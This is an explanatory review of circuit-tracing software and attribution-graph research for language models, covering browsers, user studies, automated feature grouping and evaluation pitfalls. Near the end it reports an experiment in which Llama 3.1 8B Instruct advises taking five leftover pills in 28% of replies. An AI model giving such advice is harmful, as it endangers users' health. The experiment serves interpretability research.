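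*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software intended as a simpler alternative to Neuronpedia that researchers can easily extend. The software also trains the transcoder. Training one with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, took 17 hours on eight graphics processors. In the browser, users can connect groups of features and intervene on a whole group, while the program calculates the effects in the background. The software should suit a laboratory that wants graphs for its own models, but Draye and colleagues still freeze attention and list tracing it as future work.

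Neuronpedia has mainly widened its coverage. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced graphs for Google's Gemma 3 models and software that can handle any model in a widely used format once someone writes a short description of the model's parts. In June 2026, Neuronpedia also added HeadVis, which lets users browse more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

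The most important addition for readers of circuits is attention tracing, which *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced for Qwen3-1.7B. It uses a method from the research group OpenMOSS that replaces attention with sparse features, as is already done for MLPs. The browser draws attention features as triangles and MLP features as circles. When a reader selects a triangle, the connections pane lists the features that made the model attend from one token to another. In the Dallas graph, which Lin and colleagues redrew this way, a reader can investigate why the model attended from "is" to "Dallas".

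Some of the reasons a model attends from one token to another are pairs of features, one at each token. Neither feature may have much effect without the other, so an ordinary edge from one node to another can't represent the pair properly. Listing the pairs in a side pane is a sensible solution, but it leaves part of the explanation out of the drawing. A published figure would need text or a special symbol to show the pairs.

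The same announcement presents two tools by other developers. One shows two features side by side, so users don't have to remember one while reading about the other. The other uses a method from biology to search attribution graphs for small, recurring patterns of connections.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which usually finds circuits by comparing a model's behavior on two prompts that differ in one respect. Its nodes are larger parts of the model, such as attention heads, so there are fewer of them, but a reader can't open one and find a single concept like "Texas". Readers can zoom, pan and hide weak edges in the graph. Everything is in one file, so the graph should remain usable longer than a page that depends on descriptions stored elsewhere. The paper's printed example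 uses a small five-layer model to keep the figure legible.

CircuitKIT can also show two circuits side by side, with measures of how well they agree. This is useful because different methods can give very different circuits for the same behavior. Seth and colleagues tested six methods on GPT-2 with sentences like the one about Jack and Kelly, for which earlier research had identified 15 important attention heads. Three related methods each had nine or ten of those heads among their top 15 components. Another method, CD-T, had none of them, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs. Yet its circuit reproduced the model's behavior about as well, scoring 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests where 1 means full recovery. A reader who saw only one of these circuits, in a figure or in a browser, would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

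## What is known about how well circuit graphs are read

No published study appears to have tested whether people understand a circuit better in an interactive browser than in a static figure. Browsers have become popular anyway, and Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Most of what is known about reading these graphs comes from the researchers who build the tools.

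### Two studies with human readers

The closest thing to a test of how well people read circuit graphs is a user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026). ELIA is a web application that presents three kinds of analysis, including a circuit graph, and pairs each picture with an AI-written explanation. Eighteen computer science students used it for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each kind of analysis. Novices averaged 95% correct, people with some experience of language models 98%, and experts 100%.

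Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped novices do almost as well as experts, but easy questions would produce the same scores. Every participant had the explanations, so the students may also have found the answers in the text without understanding the graph. In interviews, students often said that displays such as the main circuit graph showed too much at once. They preferred a view of a smaller part of the circuit and often relied on the person running the session for context.

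The study also reports that students clearly preferred interactive displays to static ones, but this is little evidence of whether a circuit graph should be interactive, because the students were comparing different analyses. The "static" displays were heatmaps of how much each word influenced the output, not fixed versions of the circuit graph, and elsewhere the paper calls the heatmap interactive.

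*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 61 people who had no formal background in AI, but neither of the two tools used in it showed circuit graphs. One tool, also called PatchLens, displays a grid of the words that each layer of a model comes closest to predicting. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's and see whether the answer changes. The other tool, Transformer Explainer, shows how a language model's parts fit together.

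People who used PatchLens answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, compared with 8.7 for Transformer Explainer. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers to 0.3 more. The PatchLens group rated their own understanding slightly higher. They also experimented far more, with 21 of 32 writing a prompt from scratch, as the PatchLens tutorial had suggested, compared with one of 29 in the other group. Their greater activity and confidence did not come with higher scores, so neither can be assumed to show understanding.

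Better tests wouldn't be hard to design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends testing whether people who have seen an explanation predict the model's behavior on new inputs better than people who haven't. For the Dallas graph, one group could use the browser, another a printed diagram of the 12 boxes, and a third only the prompt. All three would predict the model's answer when the "capital" supernode is suppressed. The third group matters because some people will guess "Texas" without any graph. The survey warns that such studies are expensive and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to other experts, or the reverse.

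### What researchers report from experience

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* cites an estimate of one to two hours to annotate a graph fully. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite about two hours for an experienced reader. At that rate, the 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would take one person three and a half to seven years of full-time work.

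*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its team had tried. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each satisfying account took four to eight hours, including the time spent on failures. The team itself judged which accounts were satisfying, and a satisfying account may still be incorrect. The published examples are mostly successes.

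The Anthropic researchers who introduced attribution graphs sometimes started from automatic labels for features, but in 2025 they generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels could still be wrong. When the researchers studied addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels based only on example passages. For instance, they had mistaken a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

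They also grouped features into supernodes to suit the claim they wanted to illustrate, choosing features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar outputs or had similar connections. In the acronym example, they combined three features for differently capitalized versions of "digital", because only the first letter mattered. This is a sensible way to explain a mechanism, but it makes the diagram weaker evidence that the mechanism exists. A researcher who chooses the groups after forming a hypothesis can make the graph look simpler and more consistent with the hypothesis than it is.

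The researchers didn't measure how much of the model's behavior their simplified diagrams explained, because they deliberately left out features that were necessary but uninteresting. Readers therefore have no score to help them tell whether a diagram omits routine steps or a competing explanation.

### Limits that no interface removes

Even someone who reads a graph perfectly can learn only what it contains, which is one model's response to one prompt. This can be misleading, as in the case of addition. According to Lindsey and colleagues, other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. But attribution graphs of addition show many features that act as lookup-table entries, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate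 features. A browser can't reconstruct the helix, and a reader who looks at one sum has no reason to suspect that it exists.

Comparing many prompts helps with part of this problem. Franco and colleagues trace a circuit for each prompt in a set and record which parts of the model it includes. For GPT-2 Small, the record can be a list of 156 zeros and ones, one for each attention head and MLP. A program sorts similar circuits into families and summarizes each family with a representative circuit. Readers have fewer graphs to study, but a representative circuit can hide differences within its family, as any aggregation can.

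Error nodes can make a graph nearly useless. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a malware request written with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

A graph that leaves out attention effects can miss the most interesting step. When a model chose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because something had marked option B as correct, but not how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year. Attention tracing should help with such cases in models that support it.

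Attribution graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. In the model Anthropic studied, some features promote declining to answer, and the name of a famous person suppresses them. To understand why the model gave a false answer instead of declining, a reader needs to know what suppressed those features, but they don't appear in the graph because they are inactive.

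### Letting software read the graph first

If reading takes hours, software could group and label the features before a person opens the graph. By 2025, Anthropic's researchers had tried automatic methods, such as clustering features by their connections, and found that none could produce all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues listed automation as an open question that year.

Three projects have since made progress on it. Birardi and Paulo described their method, probe prompting, in November 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues published *ADAG* in April 2026, and *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* followed later that year. All three projects compared their programs with human annotators, but on different tests.

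| Method | What it compares to form groups | Test against people | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Features' activity on related prompts | Using the groups to change the model's answer to "Austin" | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |
| ADAG | The words that activate features and the answers they promote | Predicting activating words from a description (correlation) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
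| | | Predicting promoted answers from a description (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* | Written descriptions of features | Picking a group's own feature out of ten | 81% | 67% |

**Probe prompting** tests how features behave when the wording changes. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is active on the word "is", so it might respond only to that word. On the new prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital". The program therefore labels it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

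The program put 458 of the 1,182 features in its Dallas graph into eight supernodes. To test them, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and strengthened the Texas ones. The answer changed to "Austin" in 40 cases, compared with 38 when they used human-made Texas supernodes and none when they used random features.

The program supplied the features to suppress in both conditions, so the near tie doesn't quite compare the program with people. The human annotation also grouped only about 20 features, so it achieved almost the same effect with a graph that is much easier to inspect. Birardi and Paulo ran similar tests on other subjects, without human comparisons. The method could redirect the answer in 73% of swaps between states, but in only 19% of swaps between painters. They tried several combinations of supernodes and strengths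 for each swap and counted it as a success if any combination worked, though readers of the labels wouldn't have known in advance which one to use.

**ADAG** measures two things about each feature, namely how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activity and how much it promotes each possible answer. If two features have a similarity of a in their inputs and b in their outputs, the program combines them as

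similarity = 2ab / (a + b),

after replacing negative values with 0. Two features with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 get 0.45, which is lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. If they respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, b becomes 0 and so does their combined similarity. This addresses one of the main dangers of supernodes, which is that features with opposite effects can cancel out inside a single box.

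The comparison with people tested ADAG's descriptions, not its grouping. An expert and a language model described the same eight human-made supernodes, and another language model used their descriptions to predict what activated the features and which answers the features promoted. ADAG kept the best of 20 descriptions for each supernode, which probably gave it an advantage. It also needs someone to set the number of groups by hand.

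*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses the simplest method. GPT-5 mini, a small language model from 2025, describes each feature from example passages and the outputs that feature promotes. The model then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, places any leftover features and merges groups with the same meaning. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 61 cents for one with 585 nodes.

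The test in the table favors this program because it measures how similar the descriptions in a group are, and the program used those same descriptions to form the groups. People may group features whose descriptions look unrelated because the features do the same job on one prompt. When the task was to recognize passages that activated the features, human and automatic groups did equally well, at about 82%. The program also does not use each feature's layer, position or connections. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure earlier research had found.

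The 2025 conclusion about automation therefore seems out of date for simple factual recall, but the newer results don't overturn it for harder cases. The newer tests mostly involve capitals and similar facts, while the Anthropic researchers wanted groupings that could illustrate many different mechanisms.

### Graphs made of neurons

ADAG also differs from most earlier tools in using a model's own neurons as nodes. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found learned features clearly better than neurons. But earlier in 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of learned features, which removes one of the main reasons for training a transcoder. A graph of neurons also needs no error nodes for a transcoder's mistakes.

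But a similarly sparse graph is no easier to read. For the questions about state capitals, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups, and the published drawing of the Texas circuit shows only the 50 strongest edges between those groups. The method also freezes attention, as most earlier tools do.

### Whether human explanations are a sound standard

These comparisons measure against human work, which may not be a good standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent analyze circuits from six published studies and compared its explanations with the original researchers'. The circuits' nodes were attention heads and MLPs rather than features, but the difficulties are similar. The agent agreed with the published explanations fairly often, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own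 experiments. This suggests that agreement is a poor measure of how well a system investigates.

Some published explanations were doubtful. One study described an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A program that rejected the published label would have lost points even though its answer was reasonable.

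The agent may also have already known some of the answers. Without running any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1, the language model behind the agent, could list the attention heads that GPT-2 uses for sentences like the one about Jack and Kelly, and their roles. The researchers then mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell sharply only when noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. The agent must have used the results to some extent, but it may have filled gaps from memory. Newer models have probably seen more of this literature.

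The Dallas prompt is a weak test for the same reason. Anyone asked what connects Dallas to Austin would say "Texas" without looking at a graph, and the program in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* is given the prompt as well as the features. The program succeeded on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, and it wasn't just guessing, since suppressing the features it had grouped made the correct answer less likely. But only one of the 100 graphs lacked features for the intermediate step, so the test shows that the program rarely misses a step, but not whether it would invent one that the model skipped.

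Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of attention heads without human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, while the experts' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The experts' groupings were clearly better than chance, but not good enough to treat every disagreement with them as a mistake. The score does not measure whether a group's label is correct.

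*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used in place of a human reader can predict another model's behavior without using the explanation it is given. ADAG's scores may have this weakness, since a language model could guess that something in the Dallas circuit promotes "Austin" whatever the description says. Repeating the test with the description missing or deliberately wrong would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

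Another approach is to check the research itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI evaluators that run a project's code and apply a yes-or-no checklist. One project, which studied sentences like the one about Jack and Kelly, failed four of five consistency checks, including the one on whether its results supported its conclusion. Such checks can catch claims that go beyond the experiments, but they can't show whether a reader will understand the resulting figure.

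### What is left for a person to check

A plausible label can lead readers to expect the opposite of what a group of features does. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to study a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct advise someone to take five leftover pills at once. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. The table shows this percentage after the researchers switched off a group of neurons or doubled its activity.

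| Automatic label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |

The first label works well, since removing a safety mechanism should lead to more harmful advice. But switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice, and switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated it, which is the opposite of what those names suggest. The labels may still accurately describe what activates these neurons. A reader who wants to know what a group does should therefore write down a prediction and test it before relying on the group's name.

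People also need to check the graphs that the software doesn't select. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a trial in which the program annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and another language model picked ten for people to read. The researchers found two of the ten interesting. Automating the selection saved a great deal of time, but nobody knows how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting. Reading a random sample of 20 would give a rough idea, and would take 20 to 40 hours if people annotated them in full.

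The two interesting graphs also need further checking. One came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the sentence hadn't mentioned water, and the model later named the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but "North Fork" is often part of a river's name, so the features might reflect that association without any plan. Someone could test this by suppressing the river features and seeing whether the model still writes "Fork" but then names something other than a river.
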